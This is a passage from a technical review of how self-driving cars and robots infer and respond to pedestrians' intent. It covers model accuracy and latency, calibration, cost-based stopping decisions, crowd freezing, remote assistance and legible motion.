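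The system was right in 92.3% of 112 simulated scenes, against 78.4% for a simple rule based on distance and speed. Without the six examples it scored 88.4%. Pu and colleagues report that the examples help most when behaviour is ambiguous, but in the 14 hardest scenes they raised the number correct only from nine to ten (64.3% to 71.4%). The team also trained three classifiers for comparison, which scored 73.5% to 82.4%, but tested them on only 34 of the scenes, so those scores aren't strictly comparable.

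The system correctly classified 21 of 24 real scenes from Toronto. It mistook two of the 12 people who crossed for people who were yielding, which is the dangerous kind of error. When something hid more than 15% of the person's body, the system was right in four of six cases.

Pu and colleagues do not report how long the models take to respond. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds, and if it needs five metres to brake hard, the models have about 1.2 seconds to answer. The simulator ran in a mode that can pause its clock until the software responds, so the simulated car may not have moved while it waited for a slow answer.

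In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) measured response times. They used recordings from the virtual-reality shuttle experiment in Delft, shown from the pedestrian's point of view, and asked models whether the person would cross or yield in the next second.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
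| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, direct answer | 63.2% | 0.33 s |
| Same model, told to think step by step | 56.8% | 2.32 s |
| Same model, guided through several steps | 59.4% | 3.78 s |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, trained on the task | 77.7% | 0.12 s |

When the model used step-by-step reasoning, its answer arrived after the second it was supposed to predict and was less accurate. In one clip, the model inferred that the shuttle was moving and had already passed, but the shuttle had stopped in front of the pedestrian. Newer models may reason better, and a car's camera has a different view, but a small model trained on the task seems better for decisions needed within a second or two. A slower model could still help with things that change slowly, such as whether the person is waiting for a bus.

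If a model answers only "yielding", its answer can't be combined with other evidence and doesn't distinguish a 51% chance from a 99% chance. Vinkestijn and You instead read the weights that their model gives to "yes" and "no" before it answers, and divide the weight for "yes" by the sum of the two. This gives a number between zero and one that they can average with the path model's score. Checking the number's calibration shows whether it can be treated as a probability.

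### Noticing that the model of a person is failing

With all three approaches, a robot will sometimes meet a person who doesn't behave as its model assumes. Fisac and colleagues proposed that the robot watch for this by estimating β as it goes. Researchers usually interpret a low β as irrational behavior, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the robot's model fits this person badly, and they call β "model confidence".

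Suppose the car's only forecast is that the person is walking to the bus stop. The car starts with equal weight on two values of β. At 3.5 the forecast is informative, and at zero all four possible steps are equally likely. A step towards the road has a probability of 0.12 if β is 3.5 and 0.25 if β is zero. The weight on 3.5 therefore falls from 50% to 33% after one such step, 20% after two and 11% after three. The forecast then spreads almost evenly in every direction, so the car has to leave room on all sides of the person. Two steps towards the bus stop would bring the weight on 3.5 back to about 50%.

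If the car has several goals on its list, it can first check whether another one explains the person's steps. Someone pacing while on the phone fits none of them, so a wide forecast of where they might go better reflects the car's uncertainty.

To test the idea, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same room. Some people walked around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about. A drone that kept updating β almost always stayed at a safe distance from them and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. When people headed for a destination missing from the drone's list, updating β saved several seconds without bringing the drone closer to them. When the model was complete, updating β made little difference.

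Later work also looks for unfamiliar inputs. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure how far each new case lies from the training examples, relative to how much those examples vary. When their predictor answered only for the most familiar 80% of cases, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the excluded cases was therefore at most about two points below average, so unfamiliarity was a weak guide to error in this study. Checking for unfamiliar inputs also catches different problems from checking whether a person moves as forecast. A man pacing with a phone, for example, may look entirely familiar in a camera image and be detected only because he doesn't follow the forecast.

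Fisac and colleagues' method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, an assumption that suits a small drone better than a car. The walkers were recorded, so they couldn't react.

### When there is no intent yet

The detailed video studies described earlier suggest a more basic objection. They treat the meaning of a movement as something two parties settle through their successive moves. On this view, the person at the kerb has shown some interest in crossing but may not have decided whether to cross or wait. What they do next depends on what the car does. Better cameras and larger models wouldn't help in that case, because the person hasn't yet formed an intent to detect.

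Research on crossing decisions partly supports this. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, a 2024 modelling paper, reviews evidence that a car's braking mainly influences late decisions, and that pedestrians are more confident about crossing when drivers stop well short. People who decide early, while the car is still some distance away, behave much the same whether or not it will yield. The objection therefore applies best to people who hesitate, who are also the ones a car most needs to understand. Pedestrians also keep making decisions after they leave the kerb. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) treats a crossing as a series of choices to speed up or slow down as an automated vehicle approaches.

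Of the seven cues in Vinkestijn and You's experiments, the most useful was the speed of the car carrying the camera. For predictions four seconds ahead, speed alone gave an F1 score of 0.56, as good as all seven cues together, while the other six gave 0.38. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that speed can bias predictions, and suggest using how fast the gap between person and car is changing.

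The likely explanation is that people drove the cars in these recordings. A driver slows for somebody who looks ready to cross, and that person then crosses partly because the car has slowed. A predictor that uses the car's speed therefore relies on the driver's judgement. A robotaxi has no driver to supply that judgement, and if the car slows because of its own forecast, its falling speed will seem to confirm that forecast.

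Modellers can reply that they don't need a fixed intent. Instead of one probability of crossing, they can estimate one for each thing the car might do. Suppose the person crosses with a probability of 0.85 if the car slows now and 0.15 if it keeps its speed. If the car is equally likely to do either, the overall probability is 0.50, a number that describes neither situation. *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, published in 2025, surveys models of this kind, including some that treat the encounter as a game in which each side responds to the other. (How a car should choose between slowing and continuing is the subject of the next section.)

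This reply concedes the main point and makes good use of it, but the two numbers are hard to get. In ordinary recordings, drivers slow for people who already look likely to cross, so the share who cross after a car slows is higher than it would be if the car slowed for everyone. Experiments that vary yielding on purpose avoid this problem, as the Delft study did, though only in virtual reality. Simulated people are not yet a reliable substitute. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), which trains simulated drivers and pedestrians together, drivers in some versions barely slowed, while those in another braked earlier and harder than real drivers.

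A conditional forecast also covers only the responses that its designers thought of. The person might answer a slowing car with another wave.

### Checking that 70% means 70%

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which forecasts when drivers will change lanes, sets out the usual check. Testers sort the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. In each bin they compare the average forecast with how often the event happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

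expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin × |average forecast − observed frequency|)

Suppose a car estimated about a 70% chance that each of 200 people would cross, and 142 of them (71%) did. If the estimates were accurate, chance alone could still put the figure between about 64% and 76%. With only 20 people, the range would be 50% to 90%, too wide for the check to be much use. Narrowing it to three points either side takes about 900 people with estimates near 70%.

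A system can have a low overall calibration error and still make large errors in its confidence. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) describes a system that listens for pedestrians, with an overall calibration error of only 0.07 to 0.08. The system was far too confident when it reported a pedestrian, which was correct about 18% of the time, and not confident enough when it reported none, so the two errors cancelled out. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of forecast.

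A well-calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. In the Toronto test set, 27% of the samples four seconds ahead were of people who crossed. A predictor that gave everybody a 27% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated on those samples, but it wouldn't distinguish the people who crossed from those who didn't, so testers also need a measure such as AUC.

Calibration also doesn't carry over from one place to another. In samples taken one second before the event, 28% of the people in the Toronto data crossed, compared with 50% in JAAD. If the cues meant the same in both, a 50% forecast from a predictor calibrated in Toronto should be 72% in JAAD, and developers could correct it with a new prior. If the cues mean something different, as the wave did on the two streets, developers have to measure the likelihood ratios again. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which intent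 classifiers lost 25% to 40% of their performance when moved to another region.

The car's own behaviour can also distort the check. If the car stops whenever it forecasts a chance of crossing above 70%, some people will cross because it stopped, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. Testers should record what the car did and compare each outcome only with the forecast that assumed that action.

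Low probability estimates need the most care. If a car estimates a 1% chance that each person will step into the road and 5% of them do, the four-point gap barely affects the overall error, but the car will meet five times as many people in the road as it planned for. Confirming that the true rate is 1% and not 2% takes well over a thousand encounters where the car made that estimate.

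## Acting while a person's intent is still unclear

A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. As a self-driving car approaches and slows, the two adults wave it on. The car stops beside them instead and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and yells an apology.

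The clip comes from the YouTube videos mentioned earlier, which Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes the clip. It is reasonable for a car to slow near pedestrians, stop for them, and move off when nobody has crossed for 11 seconds. This car got into trouble because it did these things without regard to what the family was doing at the time.

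### The halting problem

This is another example of what Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen call the halting problem (unrelated to the one in computer science), in which a stopped machine leaves people unsure what it will do next. The family had offered to let the car go first. When it stopped, it seemed to be declining their offer and letting them go first instead. They took a while to trust that it would wait, and when they accepted, the car stopped yielding.

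The same thing happens between vehicles. Brown and colleagues, whose airport robots also halted in people's way, describe self-driving cars that seem to wait for another car but start to move just as it does. Both cars then stop in a standoff.

At American four-way stops, drivers have to work out who arrived first. Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars stop at these junctions and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and have to stop again. Brown also reports cars halting because another driver was slow to enter the junction, or because a traffic cone was slightly out of place.

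Drivers in a standoff at a junction usually resolve it quickly because one edges forward and the other notices. The longer either takes to notice, the more often both set off. Suppose two drivers each pick a random moment within the next four seconds to set off, and each holds back if they have already noticed the other moving. If both take half a second to notice, they both set off in 23% of encounters. If one of them is a machine that takes 1.5 seconds, the figure rises to 42%. A machine that waits for the other car to stop completely may also get stuck, because drivers at these junctions often keep creeping.

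### Why cautious machines stop so often

The car's choice can be written as a comparison of costs. The numbers here are illustrative. Going when the person crosses costs 100, which averages over hard braking, people jumping back and the occasional injury. Waiting for someone who doesn't cross costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the person crosses:

expected cost of going = 100 × *p*

expected cost of stopping = 1 × (1 − *p*)

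If going at the wrong moment is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, stopping is better once the probability that the person will cross passes 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%.

This casts some doubt on the idea that the family's car simply failed to understand a wave. In the previous section's example, a wave meaning "go on" left the probability of crossing at 0.30. A car that had read the wave perfectly would still stop, because the expected loss is 30 for going and 0.70 for stopping. It would go only if the probability fell below 1%, which would take further evidence strong enough to cut the odds of crossing by a factor of about 42. Better gesture recognition alone won't often provide that evidence.

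A third choice is for the car to slow early, while it is still well short of the person, and see how they respond. Suppose this adds a penalty of 0.2 for lost time whatever happens. The car then continues to a stop if the person steps out, and drives on if they stay put or wave again. If the response makes the person's intent clear, the total penalty is just 0.2.

| Probability of crossing | Keep going | Stop | Slow early and see |
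| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 80 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Slowing early is better than stopping when the probability that a person will cross is below 80%, and better than going when it is above 0.2%. Nearly every uncertain encounter at a kerb falls between those two values.

The table uses one probability for all three choices, although people respond to what the car does. With the previous section's figures, the person crosses with a probability of 0.15 if the car keeps its speed and 0.85 if it slows. The expected loss is then 15 for going and 0.15 for stopping, so the car may as well stop straight away.

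### When the response doesn't settle it

People don't always give a clear answer. If the response is clear in only half of encounters and the car stops in the others, slowing early at a 30% chance of crossing now has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55, which is still better than stopping. But stopping becomes the better choice once the chance of crossing exceeds 60%, down from 80%. If only one response in five is clear, slowing early never beats stopping, because the car learns too little to justify it.

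A misleading response is worse than an unclear one. Suppose 2% of the people who cross initially appear to be staying put. With the same 30% chance that a person crosses, a car that relies on the response will drive on as someone steps out in 0.6% of encounters. That adds 0.6 to the expected loss and brings the total to 0.8, more than the 0.7 for stopping. The car would do better than stopping only if it misread fewer than one in 60 of the people who cross.

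But slowing also makes mistakes less harmful. A car at half the speed needs a quarter of the braking distance. If this cuts the harm from a mistake from 100 to 25, the total falls to 0.35, and slowing early is again clearly better. This seems a better reason to slow early than the information gained, since it holds even when the person doesn't respond.

The calculation so far assumes that a stop does no harm beyond the delay. But suppose one needless stop in 50 ends as it did for the family, with people stepping out as the car moves off. The average penalty for a needless stop is then 1 + 100/50 = 3. The threshold for stopping rather than going rises from 1% to 2.9%, and slowing early is better than stopping up to a probability of 0.93. A person who wants to cross may also not realise that the car has stopped for them, which leaves both waiting. The next section covers how to make a stop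 readable.

### The freezing robot problem

The decision is harder when more than one person is at the kerb. If 20 people are standing along a street and each has a 0.1% chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one of them will is about 2%. That is twice the threshold, so a car that only chooses between going and stopping will not move.

Roboticists call a version of this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its planner rates every path through a crowd as too risky. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to an "uncertainty explosion". The further ahead the robot forecasts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until those areas together cover every path.

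According to the same paper, which follows earlier work here, even perfect forecasts of each person don't prevent freezing if the robot has no model of cooperation. For example, suppose four people, each half a metre wide, are walking towards a robot, evenly spaced across a corridor four metres wide. The gaps between them are 40 centimetres and the robot is 60 centimetres across. A planner with perfect forecasts of where all four would walk if the robot weren't there will correctly find no way through. But if two neighbours each move aside by 15 centimetres, as people often do for one another, the gap between them widens to 70 centimetres and the robot can fit.

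Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built this expectation into a planner. They treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and scored every combination of paths together:

probability of all the paths ∝ each person's own forecast, multiplied together × a penalty for every pair that comes too close

The penalty at each moment is 1 − α × exp(−distance ÷ 2*h*²), where α sets its strength and *h* the safety margin. With α at 1 and *h* at half a metre, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.39 when two people are 25 centimetres apart, and by 0.98 when they are two metres apart. In the best-scoring combination of paths, everybody, including the robot, usually gives way a little. The robot takes the next step of its path in that combination, then recalculates.

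The team tested this at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where the robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. About 800 attempts over three months produced 488 completed runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the most complete version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements well but did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

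A human operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout and probably influenced the crowd. But the operator was there for every planner, and the differences between planners are large. The team also had to make the robot bigger and give it a head and a sun hat, because people in the crowd had hardly noticed the first version and could not make room for a robot they hadn't seen.

### Moving in order to find out

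Slowing early to see what a person does is a simple case of acting to gather information. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) shows how a car could plan such moves. The car has to work out whether another driver is attentive or distracted. It measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%. For each possible manoeuvre, the car predicts how an attentive and a distracted driver would respond, and calculates how much seeing the response would reduce the entropy on average. It then picks the manoeuvre with the highest total of expected information gain and a driving score that covers progress and collision avoidance.

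The car produced recognisable probes that nobody had specifically programmed. It nudged into the other driver's lane, braked slightly in front of them, or inched into a junction. Attentive drivers tended to slow down or leave more room, while distracted ones carried on.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a simple driving simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified whether they were paying attention more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. It also backed off from distracted drivers, and at the junction it reversed to make space. In a follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car reversed to get the other driver to go first.

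Sadigh and colleagues tested only eight young drivers in a simulator, which is weak evidence. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether people accept being probed, and that they assumed a driver's state stays the same, although a defensive driver might turn aggressive when a car noses into their lane. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) later extended the method to groups, and *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) extended it to lane changes in which each side's moves also inform the other.

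For pedestrians, the choice of probe matters more than the mathematics. Inching forward and slowing down both yield information, but only slowing is safe when the person isn't looking. If the car inches towards a distracted person, the sign of their distraction is that they fail to move, and that is when the car is most likely to hit them. If the car slows instead and the person doesn't respond, it loses a second or two.

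### A game of chicken

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, trace freezing to a different cause. They argue that pedestrians who learn that a car always yields will step in front of it every time, so the car will make no progress in busy places. Their remedy is based on chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

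In Camara and Fox's version of the game, sequential chicken, a pedestrian and a car approach the same square of a grid at right angles. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but reaching the square together is far worse. Camara and Fox solve the game backwards from the last turn and find that each side should yield with a probability that rises as the two get closer.

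In a single turn with the values used earlier, whoever yields loses 1, and if both go, each loses 100. If the car always yields, the pedestrian should always go. The pedestrian has a reason to yield only if the car goes at least 1% of the time, and the car has a reason to yield only if the pedestrian goes at least that often. When both go 1% of the time, they end up in a standoff in 98% of turns and collide in one turn in 10,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each with 50 encounters a day, would have 15 collisions a day. Increasing the loss from a collision makes collisions rarer, but the car then also goes less often, which makes the threat harder to notice.

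Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" and look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often. They mention horns and jets of water, but favour driving uncomfortably close to people who push in. Such a car would still make members of the public uncomfortable on purpose, which they acknowledge has almost no precedent in engineering.

Their claim about zero progress assumes that all pedestrians play to win. In their own experiments, the value people placed on avoiding a collision relative to saving time varied with the setting. Pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory acted as if avoiding a collision was worth about three seconds of their time. In virtual reality, with a car approaching, people put avoiding a collision far above saving time. The family at the kerb had nothing to fear from a slowing car but waved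 it on anyway. The later section on local norms considers whether people learn to exploit cars that always yield. On present evidence, a car has less need to threaten pedestrians if it responds promptly when they give way.

### Fifty drivers and three kinds of car

An experiment with human drivers gives some idea of what happens when a car always yields. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 50 New Yorkers driving in virtual reality through a four-way junction with yield signs. The drivers met three kinds of automated car. One always yielded and went only when the way was clear, one never yielded, and one responded to the driver, using a neural network trained on how people behave with each other. The automated car matched the driver's speed on the approach, so the two arrived together and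 had to settle who went first.

Adding up the trials gives the share in which the human driver went first. The last column also includes a layout where neither party had clear priority.

| Automated car | When the car had priority | When the driver had priority | All trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Responds | 45% | 69% | 58% |
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 76% |

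The car that always yielded still went first in 24% of trials, because some drivers let it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that everyone takes advantage of such a car, although these were drivers rather than pedestrians, and they had little time to learn the car's habits. The order of crossing followed formal priority most closely with the responsive car, for which the two columns differ by 24 percentage points. The difference was nine points for the car that always yielded, since yielding to everyone discards the priority rule that would otherwise have settled who went first.

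Broaddus and colleagues then fitted what they call response maps, which predict how hard a driver will brake or accelerate from where both vehicles have been over the previous three seconds. They allowed half a second for the driver to react:

driver's pedal input = weights × driver's recent positions + weights × car's recent positions + constant

Changing the automated car's position in this formula showed how a driver would respond to it at each spot. In 19 of 31 combinations of layout, car and crossing order, the resulting maps showed the expected pattern, in which drivers braked as the car came near, waited, and accelerated once it had passed.

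One exception was a layout where the automated car went first. Drivers there braked for the yielding and responsive cars but accelerated behind the one that never yielded, since they could tell it would soon be out of the way. Another was the junction without clear priority, where drivers facing the yielding car accelerated early, then braked and waited, then accelerated again. This looks like a false start, prompted by a car that offered to wait and then went.

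The maps are only rough. Broaddus and colleagues report that every map had a mean squared error below 1, but the pedal input runs from −1 to 1, so always predicting zero would also score no worse than 1. The two worst maps scored 0.63 and 0.59, so the maps capture something, but the counts of who went first are the more reliable result.

### Timing

A car can make the right choice too late. Pelikan told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Nobody minds when a computer program pauses to work something out, but people on a street treat a car's pause as a move and respond to it. She argues that if people are making space for a car, it should be able to accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

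An offer therefore expires quickly. When the adults waved, the car had perhaps two seconds to accept by rolling past. After that, the sensible course was to stay put and let the family cross, but the car did neither. Participants in Camara and Fox's virtual reality study also preferred a car that decided quickly.

Their model of trust helps to put a distance on "early". Between two distances from the pedestrian, the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way:

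shortest stopping distance = speed × car's reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × friction × gravity)

distance the pedestrian needs = car's speed × pedestrian's reaction time + car's width × car's speed ÷ walking speed

A car travelling at 30 km/h on a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and a reaction time of half a second, needs about 9 metres to stop. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it travels about 19 metres in the time a pedestrian takes to react, assumed to be one second, and walk across its width at 1.4 m/s. A person who steps out when the car is closer than 19 metres has to trust it to brake. A car that needs to learn a person's intent should therefore slow visibly before it gets that close, while the person can still choose freely. At 10 km/h the two distances shrink to about 2 and 6 metres, so slow cars have more time to negotiate.

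An agent can also act too soon. Based on a study of crossings near the University of Leeds, Camara and Fox suggest that a car should drive normally until it has observed seven to ten relevant features of the encounter, such as a turned head or a slowing step, and then begin to negotiate.

Once a car has stopped for somebody, it needs a rule for starting again. A workable one is to wait until nobody near its path has moved towards it for a full second, then set off at no more than 1 m/s. At that speed it can stop within about 60 centimetres, so if the people it stopped for step out at the same moment, it can stop again without making them jump back to the pavement.

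### When to ask a remote human

Robotaxi companies employ people who can advise a car that is unsure what to do. Waymo says its staff answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can use or reject the advice. The median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

Most of the delay in remote advice comes from the human adviser rather than the network. At 30 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres during a network round trip of 0.3 seconds. If the adviser then needs ten seconds to look at the scene and decide, the car travels another 83 metres. The advice therefore comes too late to help with a wave from the kerb unless the car stops to wait for it, which brings back the problem of halting.

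There also aren't enough remote helpers to ask. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 human agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle 8,400 requests an hour, fewer than three per car. No company told Senator Ed Markey how often its staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how close the service runs to that limit.

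Asking for help makes sense when the car expects to wait longer without it. If a needless ten-second wait carries a penalty of 1, ten seconds spent on a request carries the same penalty, so the car gains nothing by asking about a pedestrian who will have crossed or walked off by then. Asking helps a lot when a lane is blocked, or after a second false start with the same driver. The car should send the request as soon as it detects the obstruction, while it is still slowing, and cancel it if the way clears.

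The answer also describes a scene that is several seconds old, so the car has to check it against what its sensors detect now. Every company assured Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that assurance.

Remote staff can do little to move a stuck car, so what the car does while it waits matters a great deal. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a car that pauses in traffic for help, where a human driver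 wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop.

An outage also causes many cars to send requests at once. If 500 cars did so in the same minute, 70 people taking 30 seconds per request would need more than three and a half minutes to answer them all.

### Measuring smooth interaction

Collision counts would show nothing wrong with the family's encounter. Four other measures would pick it up, and each needs a definition that two observers can apply to the same video and agree on. These are workable ones:

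| Measure | Definition | The family's encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standoff | Both sides could go, but neither moves faster than 0.3 m/s for three seconds | One, during the 11-second stop |
| False start | One side sets off, then stops or turns back within two seconds because the other moved | One, by the family |
| Needless wait | The car stays stopped for people who have waved it on, or who don't cross within five seconds | One, of 11 seconds |
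| Near miss | Someone has to jump, swerve or brake hard, or both use the same spot less than a second apart | One |

Testers should report all four per 1,000 encounters, because improving one can worsen another. For example, a car that never stopped would have no needless waits but more near misses. Near misses take the most data to measure. By the 3/*n* rule, a car with none in 1,000 encounters could still have a true rate of three per 1,000. A few hundred encounters are enough to show whether needless waits are common.

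The tests have to involve people who can respond to the car. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that developers often test their software against recorded movements or simulated drivers. A recorded pedestrian can't react when the car hesitates, so a replay can't produce a real standoff.

Scarì and colleagues also recommend measuring how an encounter feels to the other person. In their test of a merging manoeuvre, they recorded how safe drivers felt, how they rated the other vehicle's behaviour, how hard they had to work and whether the merge succeeded. They compared the results with merges between two human drivers. The same baseline would be useful at the kerb, since people get into standoffs with each other too. Asking people also reveals when a pedestrian gives up on a confusing car and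 walks further along the street to cross, which none of the four counts include.

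## Showing intent through movement

Once a car has decided to let the person at the kerb cross, it has to make this clear, mainly through how it moves.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.

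Moving predictably can conflict with showing intent early. If two bottles stand close together, a hand that reaches straight for the one on the right is predictable, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which bottle it will pick up. Swinging out to the right first is less expected but makes the choice clear sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for what the observer believes at each moment:

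P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C − V(here→G)) ÷ exp(−V(start→G))

G is one of the possible goals, and P(G) is how likely it seemed before the robot moved. C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length. V(here→G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the robot's present position, and V(start→G) is the lowest cost from the start. Together, these costs measure how much of a detour the robot has made if it is heading for G. A robot can use the same reasoning to infer a pedestrian's goal, but here the person is watching the robot.

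The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, so a correct guess at the start counts for more than one just before the robot arrives. A common choice for f(t) is the time remaining.

Suppose a delivery robot is eight metres from someone standing in the middle of a wide pavement. It will pass one metre to the right of them, but as far as they know, it could pass one metre to the left. Each metre of path carries a penalty of 3.5, the value used earlier for pedestrians. The robot can take a straight line to the passing point, move over in the first two metres, or move over in the last two.

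| Distance covered towards the person | Straight line | Early shift | Late shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 4 m | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 6 m | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Legibility (rows weighted 3, 2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Path length | 8.06 m | 8.24 m | 8.24 m |

The 0.76 comes from the robot's distances to the two points after the early shift, which are 6.00 metres to the right-hand point and 6.32 to the left-hand one. Multiplying the difference of 0.32 metres by 3.5 gives odds of exp(1.14), or about 3.1 to 1. The early shift adds only 17 centimetres to the straight line. The late shift adds the same distance but doesn't show which point the robot is heading for until it is two metres away.

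### How much exaggeration helps

The robot would score even higher on this formula if it swerved three metres to the right at the start, which would raise the first probability to 0.96. But the path would be almost two metres longer, and the person might reasonably think the robot was going into a shop. The formula can't represent that interpretation because the shop isn't on its list of goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on people recruited online, who watched a dot, a robot or a human reach for one of two goals and stopped the video once they knew which. On a score that rewards early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would give 2.5. The effect was small. In a second experiment, 297 people each saw a dot follow one of seven paths, which ranged from less to more exaggerated. Scores rose with exaggeration at first and then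 stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less sure of the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a path may become and look for the most legible path within that limit. Even within this limit, exaggeration doesn't always help. With three goals in a row, the most legible way to reach the middle one is to go straight there, since any swerve suggests one of the others.

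### Braking, stopping and setting off

A car near a pedestrian will usually either give way or go first. It should show which early, by doing something it would be unlikely to do if it had the other intention. Slowing down 25 metres away, for example, suggests that the car will give way, because a car that is going first has little reason to slow down there.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h plans to stop at the line where a person wants to cross. It can brake gently from 23 metres (1.5 m/s²) or hard from 10 metres (3.5 m/s²). The person starts walking one second after the car starts braking and needs 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. With gentle braking, the lane is clear while the car is still three metres from the line and moving at 11 km/h, so it doesn't have to stop. With hard braking, the car stops and waits for about a second. If it then accelerates at the same rate in both cases,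 braking early saves almost three seconds.

But gentle braking is harder to notice. If the person needs two seconds to see it, the time saved falls to about 1.4 seconds. A sensible compromise is to brake firmly at first and then roll slowly, because the early drop in speed is what people need to see.

The costs below are also illustrative and assume a normal speed of 30 km/h.

| Movement | What a pedestrian may take it to mean | Effect on the car's journey |
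| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake early | "It's letting me go" | Saves one to three seconds if they cross; loses 0.7 if they don't and the car speeds up after two seconds |
| Brake late | "It isn't going to stop" | Keeps its speed for longer, but often has to stop completely |
| Stop five metres short | "I have room to cross" | Loses 0.6 seconds |
| Stop at the line | "It might be about to go" | No extra loss |
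| Shift sideways in the lane | Depends on the direction | Almost no loss |
| Creep forward | "It's going next" | Gains little, and may cause a false start |
| Pull away briskly | "It has accepted my offer" | Saves two seconds if it accelerates at 2 m/s² rather than 1 |

A car should start slowly, as recommended earlier, and speed up briskly only once people have clearly let it go or have finished crossing.

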